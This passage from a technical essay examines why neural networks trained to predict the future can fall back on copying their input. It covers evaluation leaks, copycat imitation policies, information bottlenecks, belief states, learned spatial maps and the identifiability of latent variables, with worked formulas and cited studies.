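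A decoder can also bypass the representation without copying. *World Models as Native Latent Action Models* (2026) describes a pretrained video model that receives the first frame of a clip and a learned code for what happens next. The model could already generate a plausible continuation from the first frame alone, so it ignored the code, which remained uninformative. The paper's solution is to make pairs of clips from the same video that share a first frame but differ in timing. For example, one clip might pause halfway, run faster or play backwards. The first frame no longer determines the correct continuation, so the model has to use the code.

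Some leaks affect evaluation rather than training. A common way to forecast a periodic series is to repeat the value from one period earlier, such as the same hour yesterday. *When Does Retrieval Help Time-Series Forecasting?* (2026) describes an error in a natural way of programming this rule. With a period of 24 steps and a forecast of 336, the program looks back 24 steps from every forecast step, so 93% of its outputs are copies of true values from inside the forecast window. On one hourly data set, this mistake made a 6% increase in error look like a 15% decrease. The researchers noticed it when their search for the best period chose a lag of two steps for every smooth series.

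Splitting the data carelessly has a similar effect. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) compared forecasts from overlapping windows cut before and after splitting the data into training and test sets. Cutting first puts some of the same time steps in both sets, which makes the measured error too low, particularly at long horizons. Zhang, Liu and their colleagues made this kind of mistake when they split the data for their velocity probes by frame. A probe appeared to recover velocity with an $R^2$ of about 0.86, but the score was an artefact of nearly identical neighbouring frames in the training and test sets. They removed the artefact by splitting the data by whole episodes.

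Designers can't always foresee the shortcuts a network will find. *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* (2015) trained a network to predict where one patch of a photograph lay relative to another. Lines and textures that run from one patch into the next would have revealed the answer, so the researchers left a 48-pixel gap between patches and randomly shifted each by up to 7 pixels. The network still found a shortcut. Camera lenses bend colours by slightly different amounts, so the separation between green and magenta shows where on the lens a patch came from. Locating both patches this way is enough to solve the task without any knowledge of objects.

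### When copying is almost as good as predicting

Even a perfectly insulated network may have little reason to do more than copy. Take a signal with mean 0 and variance 1, in which neighbouring values have correlation $a$, and predict the next value as $w x_t$. The average squared error is

$$E(x_{t+1} - w x_t)^2 = 1 - 2wa + w^2$$

Copying means $w = 1$, which gives an error of $2(1-a)$. The best choice, $w = a$, gives an error of $1 - a^2$, which is lower by $(1-a)^2$. At $a = 0.99$, copying has an error of 0.0200 and the best predictor 0.0199. A network that always outputs the mean has an error of 1, so learning to copy removes 98% of that error, and learning the best predictor reduces it by only another 0.0001.

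Sampling the same signal twice as fast raises the correlation between neighbours to about 0.995 and cuts the best predictor's advantage over copying to a quarter of what it was. Video at 30 frames per second is therefore a harder test of the argument than the ball jumping several pixels at a time, because most pixels hardly change from one frame to the next.

Researchers who train networks on physical systems have repeatedly run into this problem. *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning* (2017) reports that a robot's next state is hard to learn when successive states are too similar, because the action seems to have little effect, and that the difficulty grows as the time step shrinks. *Integration of Neural Network-Based Symbolic Regression in Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery* (2019) had its network predict several small steps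 in a row because "otherwise the system learns the identity function". *On instabilities in neural network-based physics simulators* (2024), a mathematical analysis of learned simulators, shows that a small time step can make training converge very slowly and add a substantial bias to what the network learns.

*Enfold* (2026) trained a representation for robot control on the internal states of a video generator, then tested how well a small network could predict the features of a later frame from it. Compared with ordinary image features, the representation had no advantage in predicting the next frame, which was nearly unchanged. Its advantage appeared over longer horizons, in the patches that changed most. We would expect this, since a description of the present image is already a good prediction of an image that looks the same.

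### Choosing the horizon

The most direct remedy is to place the target further ahead. If the correlation falls by the factor $a$ at each step, it is $a^k$ at horizon $k$, and we can put $a^k$ in place of $a$ in the formulas above. For $a = 0.99$ the errors are:

| Horizon (steps) | Copying | Constant output | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0200 | 1 | 0.0199 |
| 10 | 0.191 | 1 | 0.182 |
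| 69 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 200 | 1.73 | 1 | 0.98 |

At 69 steps, where the correlation has fallen to one half, the best predictor beats both trivial outputs by 0.25, its largest lead at any horizon. At 200 steps copying does very badly, but a constant output is almost as good as the best predictor, because the present contains little information about a future so distant. The network again has little to learn, even though the encoder has not collapsed. The best horizon is therefore neither very short nor very long, and it depends on how quickly the signal changes.

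Chung and colleagues found a similar pattern in speech. They suspected that a network might predict the next frame from the local smoothness of sound alone, so they trained networks to predict 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 or 20 frames ahead. After training on 360 hours of recorded speech, they used a linear classifier to identify the phone, or basic speech sound, in each frame of a different data set. The classifier's error was 50.0% on the raw sound spectrum. On features from a one-layer network, it was 39.4% at one frame ahead, 35.4% at three and 37.7% at twenty. A four-layer network gave 36.2%, 34.5% and 39.6% at the same distances.

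One-step prediction was already far better than the raw input, and a longer horizon improved it by only a few points. These small differences are not very reliable, since the results for some depths fluctuate between neighbouring horizons. The best horizon also depended on the task. When Chung and colleagues tested how well the representation distinguished speakers, the lowest error, 3.43%, came from the first layer of a network trained to predict one frame ahead.

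*Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (Ratzon and Barak, 2025) examines which of many perfect solutions a network finds. The network receives an imaginary agent's place on a line of $S$ places and a move of between $-A$ and $A$ steps, and outputs the new place. $A$ acts as the horizon. Each place has its own arbitrary code, so nothing in the input indicates that place 7 is next to place 8. Networks learn the task perfectly at any horizon, but deep networks arrange the places in order along a line in their last hidden layer only when $A$ is large enough. The necessary $A$ grows in proportion to $S$.

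With 100 places and moves of at most one step, there are 298 combinations of place and move, and a network can fit them one by one. With moves of up to 50 steps, there are 7,550 combinations to fit, but the rule "add the move to the place" stays the same. Ratzon and Barak show that the data with these longer moves have one dominant direction, which corresponds to this addition, and that gradient descent in deep networks favours solutions with few directions.

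They found the same tendency in nonlinear networks. In one test, an agent moved through four rooms whose observations changed smoothly inside each room and jumped at the doors. Networks trained on short moves mostly reproduced the similarity between neighbouring observations, while those trained on long moves joined the rooms into one continuous map. But a longer horizon was not always better. In a predictive coding network, the number of dimensions in use fell until $A$ was about half of $S$ and then rose again. Their network also receives the move as an input, whereas a video model has to predict what will happen without being given the future actions of everyone in the scene. A longer horizon therefore adds uncertainty for a video model that this experiment leaves out.

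### Skipped frames, several steps and predicted changes

Skipping frames lengthens the horizon without adding prediction steps, because each step covers more time. However, the network can miss what happens between the frames it sees. If a ball swings back and forth once every eight frames and we keep only every eighth frame, the ball appears to stand still and copying has zero error. *X-Foresight* (2026), a driving model, avoids coarse sampling because it can make motion cues disappear or become misleading. The model instead predicts short chunks of consecutive frames, with a gap of three seconds between neighbouring chunks.

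A long step can also make the dynamics much harder to learn. *On the use of recurrent neural networks for predictions of turbulent flows* (2020) trained the same network at three time steps. Increasing the step from 1 to 10 made the validation loss a thousand times larger, while reducing it to 0.1 gave no improvement. When the network also receives actions, skipping frames means it must take several actions at once. A robot arm with two controls needs two numbers per step, but ten if the model predicts five steps at once. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) points out that this enlarges the space of actions the model must cover.

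Another approach is to keep the time step small but predict several steps ahead. A copy that is off by 3 pixels after one frame is off by 30 after ten, so copying no longer gives a low error. But the network's own mistakes also accumulate. The symbolic regression study found that repeated predictions could explode towards infinity, so training began with one step and added more later. *DeltaWAM* (2026), a robot model that predicts changes between frames, had a lower error than copying the current frame at every horizon in four sets of tasks, but training its controller on six predicted steps worked better than training it on all eight.

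*Next Forcing* (2026) predicts several future chunks of video in parallel, through small extra modules attached to the main network. It gives these modules very noisy inputs so that they cannot solve the task alone and must rely on the main network's representation. Copying easily returns at the end of a clip, where some targets would lie beyond the last chunk. The method fills in those targets by repeating the last chunk, so the correct prediction for them is no change.

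In the 2017 robot study, the model predicts the change in state, $x_{t+1} - x_t$, instead of the next state. For the ball, the target becomes its velocity, 3. Copying then corresponds to an output of zero, and the loss measures how well the model predicts the change. We can also rescale the changes so that small ones produce reasonably large gradients. But a new target doesn't make an unpredictable signal more predictable. If we rescale the changes to a variance of 1 in the signal with correlation 0.99, an output of zero gives a loss of 1 and the best predictor still gives a loss of 0.995.

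*Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) applies the idea to image features, using a compact code for the difference between two moments. On simulated robot scenes, its model had a prediction error of 0.030, compared with 0.078 for an earlier model that predicts the features themselves. The two models also differ in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to predicting change.

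### Copycat policies

Copying does more damage when a network's predictions control something. In imitation learning, a network learns from recorded demonstrations to output the action that an expert would take next. This target lies in the future, but experts often repeat their last action, so the network can be right most of the time by copying it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin et al., 2020) calls this the "copycat problem". Suppose a 100-step recording shows a car waiting at a red light and driving off when the light turns green. A network that repeats the expert's previous action is right at 99 of the steps. When the same network drives the car and has braked at a red light, it repeats its own previous action, so it keeps braking after the light turns green and never leaves.

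Wen and colleagues identify two conditions for this failure. The expert's actions must be strongly correlated over time, and the network must be able to recover the previous action from its input. Two successive frames often reveal the previous action because they show how the car moved, so a network given these frames to estimate velocity can also use them to copy that action. Earlier researchers had found that adding past frames could improve predictions on held-out demonstrations while making the driving worse.

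Wen and colleagues measured copying in six simulated robots by training a separate small network to predict each action from the previous nine. The imitators' actions were easier to predict than the expert's for every robot, with an error about eight times lower for a hopping robot and almost forty times lower for a humanoid. They then trained the imitator against an adversary, a second network trained to recover the previous action from the imitator's representation. The adversary also receives the correct next action, so the imitator isn't penalized for keeping information that the two actions share. Adding the adversary and a bottleneck raised a walking robot's average reward from 592 to 1,296, compared with 2,428 for the expert.

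With the adversary alone, the hopping robot's error in predicting the expert's next action on test data was about ten times higher than before, yet its reward more than doubled, from 293 to 683. The policy with the lower prediction error was therefore the worse one. The method gave no significant improvement with image inputs, and methods that could query the expert a thousand times or more during training did better on most of the robots.

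Self-driving research still faces this problem. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes remedies such as hiding the car's past positions in half of the training examples, so that the network has to use other information about the road. But in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) found the opposite failure in diffusion policies, newer robot controllers that produce actions by gradually removing noise. Even with a long history as input, these controllers depended on their previous actions 10 to 100 times less than the expert did, while older controllers trained by simple regression still depended on them too much.

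The remedy was to make the network output its past actions along with the future ones, which on average tripled the success rate of policies with long histories. Past actions can largely be worked out from the input, so they are a reconstruction target. Predicting them helped here because the network was discarding information it needed. A follow-up study, *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026), found that the benefit seemed to depend on also freezing the part of the network that processes images, except in one task.

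How much a controller relies on the past also depends on its training. *WorldToken* (2026) trained 50 robot policies on ten steps of history and then tested them with only one or two. The success rate fell for all 50. Policies trained with the shorter history from the start recovered much of the loss, so the original policies had learned to rely on the past more than the task required.

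## What a network must represent to predict well

The main gap in the case for prediction is that, although a network cannot predict the future just by copying its input, its encoder may still pass on the raw past and leave the decoder to compute the whole prediction. In the ball example, the encoder could simply pass on the positions 10 and 13.

In the ball video, such an encoder would output the two latest frames unchanged, as 8,192 numbers. The decoder would locate the ball in each frame, compute its velocity and draw it five pixels further on, with zero loss. A linear probe on the encoder's output would recover both position and velocity perfectly, because the velocity is the difference between two weighted sums of pixels. But the probe would do equally well on the raw frames, so the encoder has added nothing. The decoder does compute the velocity, and a probe there might recover it.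 The experimenter's conclusion therefore depends partly on which layer counts as the representation.

Information theory gives the general form of the problem. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the average number of bits by which learning $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. No computation on an input $X$ can add information about a target $Y$, so every representation $Z$ satisfies $I(Z;Y) \le I(X;Y)$, and $Z = X$ reaches the maximum. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, make this point about classifiers, where $Y$ is a label. The identity encoding is maximally informative, they note, but it is not useful. They therefore charge the encoder for every bit it keeps about the input:

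$$\max \; I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(Z;X)$$

On handwritten digits, this bottleneck reduced the test error from 1.38% to 1.13%. The best codes held between 10 and 100 bits about each image. When a stronger penalty pushed the code below $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, it could no longer distinguish all ten digits and the error rose sharply.

### What a bottleneck keeps

Suppose the input at each step is two independent numbers. One is noise with variance 9, drawn independently at each step. The other is a signal with variance 1, whose successive values have a correlation of 0.95. The encoder is linear and can output only one number.

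Suppose a network must compress a signal with variance 1 and noise with variance 9 into a single number. An autoencoder has an error of 1 if it keeps the noise and 9 if it keeps the signal, so it keeps the noise. A predictive network cannot predict the next step's noise, which adds 9 to its error whatever the code contains. If the code contains the signal, the best guess at the signal's next value is 0.95 times its present value, which has an error of $1 - 0.95^2 = 0.0975$ and brings the total to 9.0975. If the code contains the noise, the total is 10, so the predictive network keeps the signal. In both tasks, a mixture of the two gives a larger error than the better choice alone.

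Prediction alone does not remove the noise. If the encoder can pass on both numbers, the prediction error is still 9.0975, and the loss does not penalize including the noise. The bottleneck forces the encoder to drop something, and the target determines what it drops.

For squared error, keeping a component with variance $v$ and correlation $a$ between successive steps lowers the reconstruction error by $v$ and the prediction error by $va^2$. Prediction therefore solves the problem of the flickering lamp, which denoising and masking did not, as long as the lamp flickers independently from frame to frame. If its brightness instead drifts slowly, with a correlation of 0.95, keeping it lowers the prediction error by about 37, while keeping the ball lowers it by at most 12. The one-number code then stores the lamp's brightness again.

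The extreme case is a background that stays fixed throughout a clip but differs between clips. We can add it to the example as a third number with variance 4.

| Kept in the code | Reconstruction error | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 5 | 14 |
| Signal | 13 | 13.0975 |
| Static background | 10 | 10 |

Training for prediction now favours representing the background, which is perfectly predictable but doesn't help forecast what the signal will do next. The background would help with recognising where someone filmed the clip, so whether representing it is a bad choice depends on the later task.

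Predicting the change between steps helps against copying, but it brings the noise back into the code unless the decoder can get the present input another way. The target no longer contains the background, but it does contain the change in the noise, $n_{t+1} - n_t$, so a code that contains $n_t$ lowers the error by 9.

### Predictive information

Squared error favours components with large variance, so rescaling the input can change which component the code keeps. Measuring information in bits instead avoids this. *Predictability, complexity and learning* (Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby) defines predictive information as the mutual information between a series' past and its future. If the signal in the example is Gaussian, its past carries $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 - 0.95^2) \approx 1.68$ bits about its future, whatever its variance. The noise's past carries none. For the static background, the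 amount has no finite limit, because its value never changes, so every additional digit of it helps predict the future.

Most of what an autoencoder has to store does not help predict the future. Suppose we toss a coin 1,000 times, and every bias was equally likely beforehand. The record of the tosses contains about 726 bits, but only about 4 of them help predict later tosses, because we can use the record only to estimate the coin's bias. A network must store the order of heads and tails to reproduce the record, but it needs only the number of heads to predict the next toss.

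Bialek and his co-authors show that when a finite number of unknown parameters govern a series, as with the coin, its predictive information grows only with the logarithm of the series' length. *Complexity Through Nonextensivity* concludes more generally that the predictive share of the total information tends to zero as the record grows. This is probably the strongest theoretical reason to prefer prediction, but it only shows how much a network could discard. A network with room for the whole record can keep it all and predict just as well.

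The past-future information bottleneck adds the missing pressure. It looks for an internal state that maximises

$$I(\text{state};\text{future}) - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\, I(\text{past};\text{state})$$

The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the result as a curve that gives the best possible prediction for each level of compression. If $\beta$ is 1 or less, the best state contains no information, because a state cannot contain more information about the future than about the past. This is the same kind of collapse that occurs in a variational autoencoder with too strong a penalty.

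Creutzig and Sprekeler (2008), in *Predictive Coding and the Slowness Principle*, worked out the simple case of Gaussian signals, a linear encoder with added noise, and the next step as the target. As $\beta$ rises, components enter the code one at a time, and their formula implies that a component with correlation $a$ enters at $\beta = 1/a^2$. In the example above, the static background enters as soon as $\beta$ exceeds 1, the signal enters at about 1.11, and the noise never enters. *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method* (2025) gives a geometric account of the same process, in which the code gains a component each time its capacity passes a threshold.

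Predictability depends only on the square of the correlation between successive values, so a value that flips sign at most steps, with a correlation of −0.95, is as predictable as a slowly changing one with a correlation of 0.95. Creutzig and Sprekeler note that this distinguishes their method from slow feature analysis, which looks for whatever changes least. They also warn that their Gaussian, linear case does not apply directly to many real problems.

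Neural networks can estimate the trade-off where no formula exists. *Characterizing information loss in a chaotic double pendulum with the Information Bottleneck* (2022) searched for the measurement of a double pendulum that is most informative about its later motion, given a limited number of bits about its present state, and repeated the search for several prediction horizons.

### Belief states

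The number of heads is enough to predict the coin because it fixes how probable each bias is. In general, let $s_t$ be the hidden state of the world and $o_t$ the observation at time $t$. The belief state $b_t$ is the probability of each hidden state given everything observed so far. Each new observation updates it:

$$b_{t+1}(s') \;\propto\; p(o_{t+1}\mid s') \sum_s p(s'\mid s)\, b_t(s)$$

The sum moves the old belief forward by one step, and the factor in front corrects it with the new observation.

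Suppose a ball is in the left or right half of a box and switches halves with probability 0.1 at each step. A sensor reports the correct half 80% of the time. If both halves are equally likely at first, one report of "left" raises the belief that the ball is on the left to 0.8. A step later, before the next report, that belief is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$, which gives a 64% chance that the sensor will report "left" again. The belief then rises to 0.92 if the sensor reports "left" and drops to 0.42 if it reports "right".

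Two histories that lead to the same belief lead to the same predictions about everything that follows, so an ideal predictor can treat them as one. In this example, it can replace a list of any length with a single number. Histories that lead to different beliefs generally require different predictions, so merging them usually makes predictions less accurate. The belief state is therefore a natural candidate for what a compressed predictive representation should contain, and researchers have looked for it inside transformers trained on text-like sequences.

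When a ball rolls behind a screen, a predictive network that keeps no record of the ball will make an error when it reappears. An autoencoder can reproduce every frame without such a record. The predictive network has to build the record from earlier frames. *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (2026) proves, for a representation computed from a single frame, that if the frame's code lacks one coordinate of the state, no predictor added afterwards can restore that coordinate.

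### A lattice hidden behind random cards

The theory so far describes what information an ideal compressed predictor keeps. In *Predictive learning as a network mechanism for extracting low-dimensional latent space representations*, Recanatesi, Farrell and colleagues (2021) tested whether an ordinary network learns such a compressed representation without an explicit penalty on information.

Twenty-five states form a five-by-five square lattice, and each state has its own random set of cards. An agent sees the cards of its present state and moves north, south, east or west, or stays where it is. The network receives the present cards and the move, and outputs the next cards. Each set of cards has its own arbitrary code, so no observation indicates which states are neighbours.

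The network can solve the task by memorizing 125 associations, one for each pair of state and move, which Recanatesi and colleagues call the combinatorial solution. But the hidden layers of their trained networks represented the lattice. When the researchers plotted the hidden activity along its two main directions of variation, the states formed a grid that was absent before training.

Their explanation starts from the hidden activity for state $s$ and move $a$, which is

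$$x_{s,a} = \tanh(w_s + w_a + b)$$

where $w_s$ and $w_a$ are learned lists of weights for the state and the move, and $b$ is a constant. Let $s'$ be the state north of $s$. The network must output the cards of $s'$ in two situations, namely when the agent moves north from $s$ and when it stays at $s'$. Suppose that the hidden activity is the same in both, so that $x_{s,N} = x_{s',0}$. The function $\tanh$ never gives the same output for two different inputs, so the sums inside it must be equal:

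$$w_s + w_N = w_{s'} + w_0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w_{s'} - w_s = w_N - w_0$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $s$, so every step north shifts the state's weights by the same amount, and every step east shifts them by another fixed amount, $w_E - w_0$. Starting from the weights of one corner, we can find the weights of every other state by repeatedly adding these two shifts, so the weights of the 25 states form a lattice.

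The derivation assumes that $x_{s,N} = x_{s',0}$, but the loss does not require this. With enough hidden units, the output layer can map two quite different patterns of activity to the same cards, and the network then memorizes. Recanatesi and colleagues report that the two patterns became nearly identical in all their simulations, so training tends to produce what the derivation assumes, but accurate prediction does not require it. The size of the lattice may also matter. One-step moves were enough here for a lattice five states wide, but in Ratzon and Barak's experiments, networks that made short moves among 100 places did not arrange them in order.

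In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to memorize the edges of a graph by giving them one node and training them to predict an adjacent one. The codes the network learned for the nodes reflected distances across the whole graph, even between nodes that never appeared together in training. The network could instead have given each node an arbitrary code and stored the edges in a lookup table. Why training produces the geometric solution remains partly unexplained.

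Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained a network on several graphs, one of which consists of long paths that branch out from a single root. For this graph, they trained it on all the edges and some complete paths, then asked it for paths to end points whose full paths it had not seen. It succeeded even on very large graphs, although a network using a lookup table would have had to chain many lookups correctly before producing the first step. They rule out several obvious explanations for the geometry, including a shortage of capacity, since the lookup table can be just as compact. In a much simpler two-layer model, they trace the geometry to a bias that arises from minimizing the loss itself, but they leave open what causes it in transformers.

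Recanatesi and colleagues also trained the lattice network without giving it the agent's moves. It still learned the lattice, though in a distorted form. It probably did so because neighbouring states share some possible next observations, which makes it efficient to represent them similarly.

### Fifty predictive and fifty non-predictive networks

In a harder task, an agent wandered at random through a square arena of 64 by 64 places with coloured walls. Five sensors, spread over a 90-degree field of view, measured the colour and distance of the wall ahead. A recurrent network, which carries its hidden activity from one step to the next, received these readings and the agent's move, and learned to predict the next readings. Many of its units became active only when the agent was in a particular part of the arena.

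Consecutive readings are similar, so the network could have achieved a low error by copying the current one. To rule this out, Recanatesi and colleagues compared each output with the true readings at earlier and later times. The outputs matched the upcoming reading best.

The researchers then trained 100 smaller networks of 100 units each, 50 to predict the next readings and 50, the autoencoders, to output the present ones. All received the same kind of input sequence, including the moves, so the autoencoders also had memory and only the target differed. The researchers measured how closely the main directions of variation in each network's activity matched the agent's position. This match improved during training in the predictive networks but not in the autoencoders.

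The activity of the predictive networks also lay on a smoother, lower-dimensional surface, according to measures that follow the surface's local curvature. But the number of dimensions rose during training when measured by counting only straight directions. We would expect this if a flat map is bent and folded into the activity space of many units, since the map must also carry enough detail to reproduce the sensor readings.

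Twelve further control networks gave similar results. The comparison is good evidence that the target matters, because it holds the architecture and the inputs fixed. But 100 units can easily copy the few readings from five sensors, so the test provides little evidence about autoencoders with a tight bottleneck. Recanatesi and colleagues also limit the conclusion to linear measures of how well the networks represent position.

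### Learning a map from pictures

Gornet and Thomson, in *Automated construction of cognitive maps with visual predictive coding* (2024), used pictures instead of sensor readings. Their agent walked between random places in a Minecraft landscape with a cave, a forest and a river with a bridge. The network received a sequence of images and learned to predict the next one, using attention to combine the images over time. To test the network's representation, they trained a second network to work out the agent's location from it. Gornet's thesis, *Predictive Coding for Cognitive Mapping* (2027, defended July 2026), reports an average error of 5.04 units in an area of 40 by 65, about the same error as adding random noise of 4 units in each direction to the true position.

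The study includes an autoencoder as a control. It reproduced its images well, with an error of 0.039 compared with 0.094 for the predictive network's forecasts, but its representation located the agent poorly. More than 80% of its location errors exceeded 13.1 units, while 80% of the predictive network's were below 7.3. Distances between the predictive network's representations carried 0.627 bits of information about physical distance, compared with 0.227 for the autoencoder's.

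However, the autoencoder received one image at a time and the predictive network received a sequence, so the gap could come from the difference in memory or the difference in target. Gornet's second environment shows the problem more clearly. It is a circular corridor with five rooms, coloured red, green, red, blue and yellow, and the two red rooms look identical. The predictive network located the agent with an average error of 0.071 units, compared with 5.004 for the autoencoder. Gornet proves that no decoder can tell identical images apart, but this also applies to a predictive network that receives one image. A network therefore needs memory to succeed in the corridor, whatever its target.

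The control used by Recanatesi and colleagues is more informative because their autoencoders had memory and still did not form a map. Memory alone may not be enough, as the corridor shows. In either red room, a recurrent autoencoder only has to output red, but a predictive network has to output green from one and blue from the other, so it must remember whether it came from the yellow room or the green one.

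In Gornet's network, additional connections carried features from the encoder to the decoder. The representation still held the map, so a strict bottleneck is apparently not always necessary, although this evidence comes from one architecture in one landscape.

The thesis also contains a theorem about when prediction must recover a map. Treat the environment as a graph whose nodes are places, each with an observation, and whose edges are possible moves. Treat the network's internal states as a second graph of the same kind. If both generate exactly the same set of observation sequences, the two graphs are identical apart from the names of their nodes, provided that three conditions hold:

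- Some path of the length considered crosses every place and every edge.
- The observations identify the path. Paths that start in different places must begin with different observations, and the places reachable from any one place must look different from one another.
- No two places have the same set of possible future observation sequences.

Together, these conditions mean that every path produces a unique sequence of observations, even if some places look alike. When the conditions don't hold, the network may learn a model of a different world. If the wallpaper on an endless plain repeats every ten columns, the agent can't tell column 3 from column 13 by what it sees, and the simplest accurate model is a cylinder. If every place looks the same, the simplest accurate model is a single point.

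The theorem does not exclude memorization, because its conditions apply to the network's graph as well as to the world's. An encoder that copies the last 20 observations treats two histories as different states even if both end in the same place. These states have the same possible futures, which breaks the third condition, so the theorem does not apply to this network. In effect, Gornet assumes the network has already merged every pair of histories it could merge, and the theorem proves that the merged states form the true map. A bottleneck could encourage this merging, but exact prediction by itself does not.

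The conclusion also concerns only connections, so it does not imply that distances in the representation match distances in the world, or that a linear probe can read them. Gornet's version for continuous spaces likewise shows only that the two spaces have the same shape up to stretching and bending. The distance measurements come from the experiments.

### When the data determine the latent variables

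Even a perfect compressor might find the wrong variables if several sets of latent variables explain the data equally well. Statisticians call latent variables identifiable when the data determine them, apart from harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that independent samples cannot identify the underlying latent variables without further assumptions. Given two or more independent latent variables, we can build new ones that each depend on all the originals and still have the same joint distribution. A matching change to the decoder gives the same distribution of observations.

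Suppose $z_1$ is the ball's position and $z_2$ its brightness, and both are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Define

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The two mixtures are also independent and normally distributed with variance 1, so no number of separate photographs is enough to tell whether the underlying variables are position and brightness or these mixtures.

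Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets, using six variants of the variational autoencoder designed to separate the factors. The random starting weights and training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the good models without labels. They also found no evidence that better separation reduced the number of labelled examples needed for a later task. Their argument applies directly to an autoencoder that receives single frames, because its loss is a sum over frames and does not change when the video is shuffled.

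The order of the frames can supply the missing information. Suppose that successive positions have a correlation of 0.95 and successive brightnesses a correlation of 0.5. The current position does not help predict the next brightness, but the mixtures are linked across time, because the covariance between $u_1$ at one step and $u_2$ at the next is $(0.95 - 0.5)/2 = 0.225$. Up to order and sign, the original variables are the only ones that evolve independently. If both correlations were 0.95, the covariance would be zero and the mixtures would again look as good as the originals.

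In that example the mixing is linear. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) reviews the case where an unknown nonlinear process, such as a camera, turns the latent variables into observations. The latent variables are then seriously unidentifiable from independent samples, but several kinds of temporal structure can make them identifiable.

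Hyvärinen and Morioka found two of these solutions. *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (2016) cuts a time series into segments and trains a network to tell which segment each observation came from. If the statistics of the latent variables change suitably between segments, the hidden layer recovers the variables, apart from a linear mixing and a distortion of each one, such as its square or absolute value. A standard method can then undo the linear mixing. *Nonlinear ICA of Temporally Dependent Stationary Sources* (2017) uses stationary signals and trains a network to distinguish pairs of neighbouring observations from pairs taken at random times. This recovers the latent variables even if they all have the same statistics, as long as their dependence on the past is sufficiently non-Gaussian.

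These results show that ordered data can contain information that shuffled data lack. Both methods train a classifier, so the results do not show that a network trained to predict raw pixels will extract that information. The proofs also assume independent latent variables, an invertible process that generates the observations, and unlimited data.

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove a related result for LeJEPA, which trains an encoder to give neighbouring observations similar representations. It also keeps the representations normally distributed so that they cannot collapse. If the latent variables are Gaussian and all have the same correlation over time, the best encoder recovers them up to a rotation.

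Nonlinear distortions of a latent variable change faster than the variable itself. Take a standard Gaussian latent variable $z$ with a correlation of 0.95 between successive steps. The distorted feature $(z^2 - 1)/\sqrt{2}$ also has variance 1, but its correlation is only $0.95^2 = 0.9025$. Its average squared change per step is 0.195, compared with 0.1 for $z$, so the loss favours $z$. Klindt and colleagues also prove that, within the class of worlds they consider, a linear match is guaranteed only for Gaussian latent variables. The position of a ball that is equally likely to be anywhere in the frame is not Gaussian, so the general guarantee is weaker, and the representation may match position only as a ruler with unevenly spaced marks would.

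The rotation is harmless for a linear probe, which can undo it, but it matters for anyone who wants to act on one variable at a time. *DSReg* (2026) points out that a representation can contain the whole state and predict well even when every learned variable mixes all the physical factors. A controller meant to move one object, or a monitor meant to watch one quantity, then has no single variable to use. The method adds a term intended to recover the individual variables, though not their order or sign.

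*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) treats predicting the effects of actions as a separate problem from finding the state. In its linear model, the next state is $z_{t+1} = Az_t + Ba_t$ plus noise, where $a_t$ is the action. If the data come from a controller that always chooses $a_t = Kz_t$, the next state is $(A + BK)z_t$ plus noise, and many different pairs of $A$ and $B$ fit the data equally well. A network could therefore predict the future under this controller as well as the noise allows and still be wrong about what would happen if someone else chose the actions. Recanatesi and colleagues avoided this problem by having their agent wander at random, so that its moves did not depend on what it saw.

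## Prediction against reconstruction in the same network

Testing whether the training target matters requires changing only the target. Recanatesi and colleagues did this with sensor readings, and since 2012 others have made similar comparisons with video, sound and models of the brain. Prediction does better in many of these comparisons, but not all.

### Filters and rotating faces

Palm trained the Predictive Encoder on natural video with a plain prediction loss, without the kind of penalty that autoencoders often need. Its hidden units learned to detect patterns like those that excite neurons in macaque V1, the first cortical area to process visual input. A convolutional version trained on natural scenes gave similar results. Ordinary autoencoders had failed to learn useful representations in such settings, according to *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Structure using Predictive Generative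 Networks*.

Palm showed that a network can learn orderly filters from prediction alone, but edge detectors are far from an abstract representation. Reconstruction can also produce edge detectors. In *Sensory cortex is optimized for prediction of future input*, Singer, Teramoto and colleagues (2018) trained a sparse coding model, which reconstructs its input using as few active units as possible, and its units learned edge detectors much like those of V1.

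William Lotter, Gabriel Kreiman and David Cox compared the two targets more directly in their 2015 paper on predictive generative networks. Their network had a convolutional encoder, a recurrent layer and a decoder. On videos of three balls bouncing in a box, it predicted the next frame with an average squared error of 0.65, compared with 11.86 for copying the last frame and 2.79 for the best earlier model they cite. The network therefore did more than copy, but they did not train an autoencoder on these videos, so this result does not show which target gives the better representation.

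They made that comparison with computer-generated faces. Each video showed a different face turning at a random speed from a random starting angle. The predictive network received five frames of 150 by 150 pixels and learned to output the sixth. The autoencoder used the same architecture and videos, but received all six frames and learned to output the last one. It could not simply copy that frame, because the recurrent layer had 1,024 units and the frame had 22,500 pixels.

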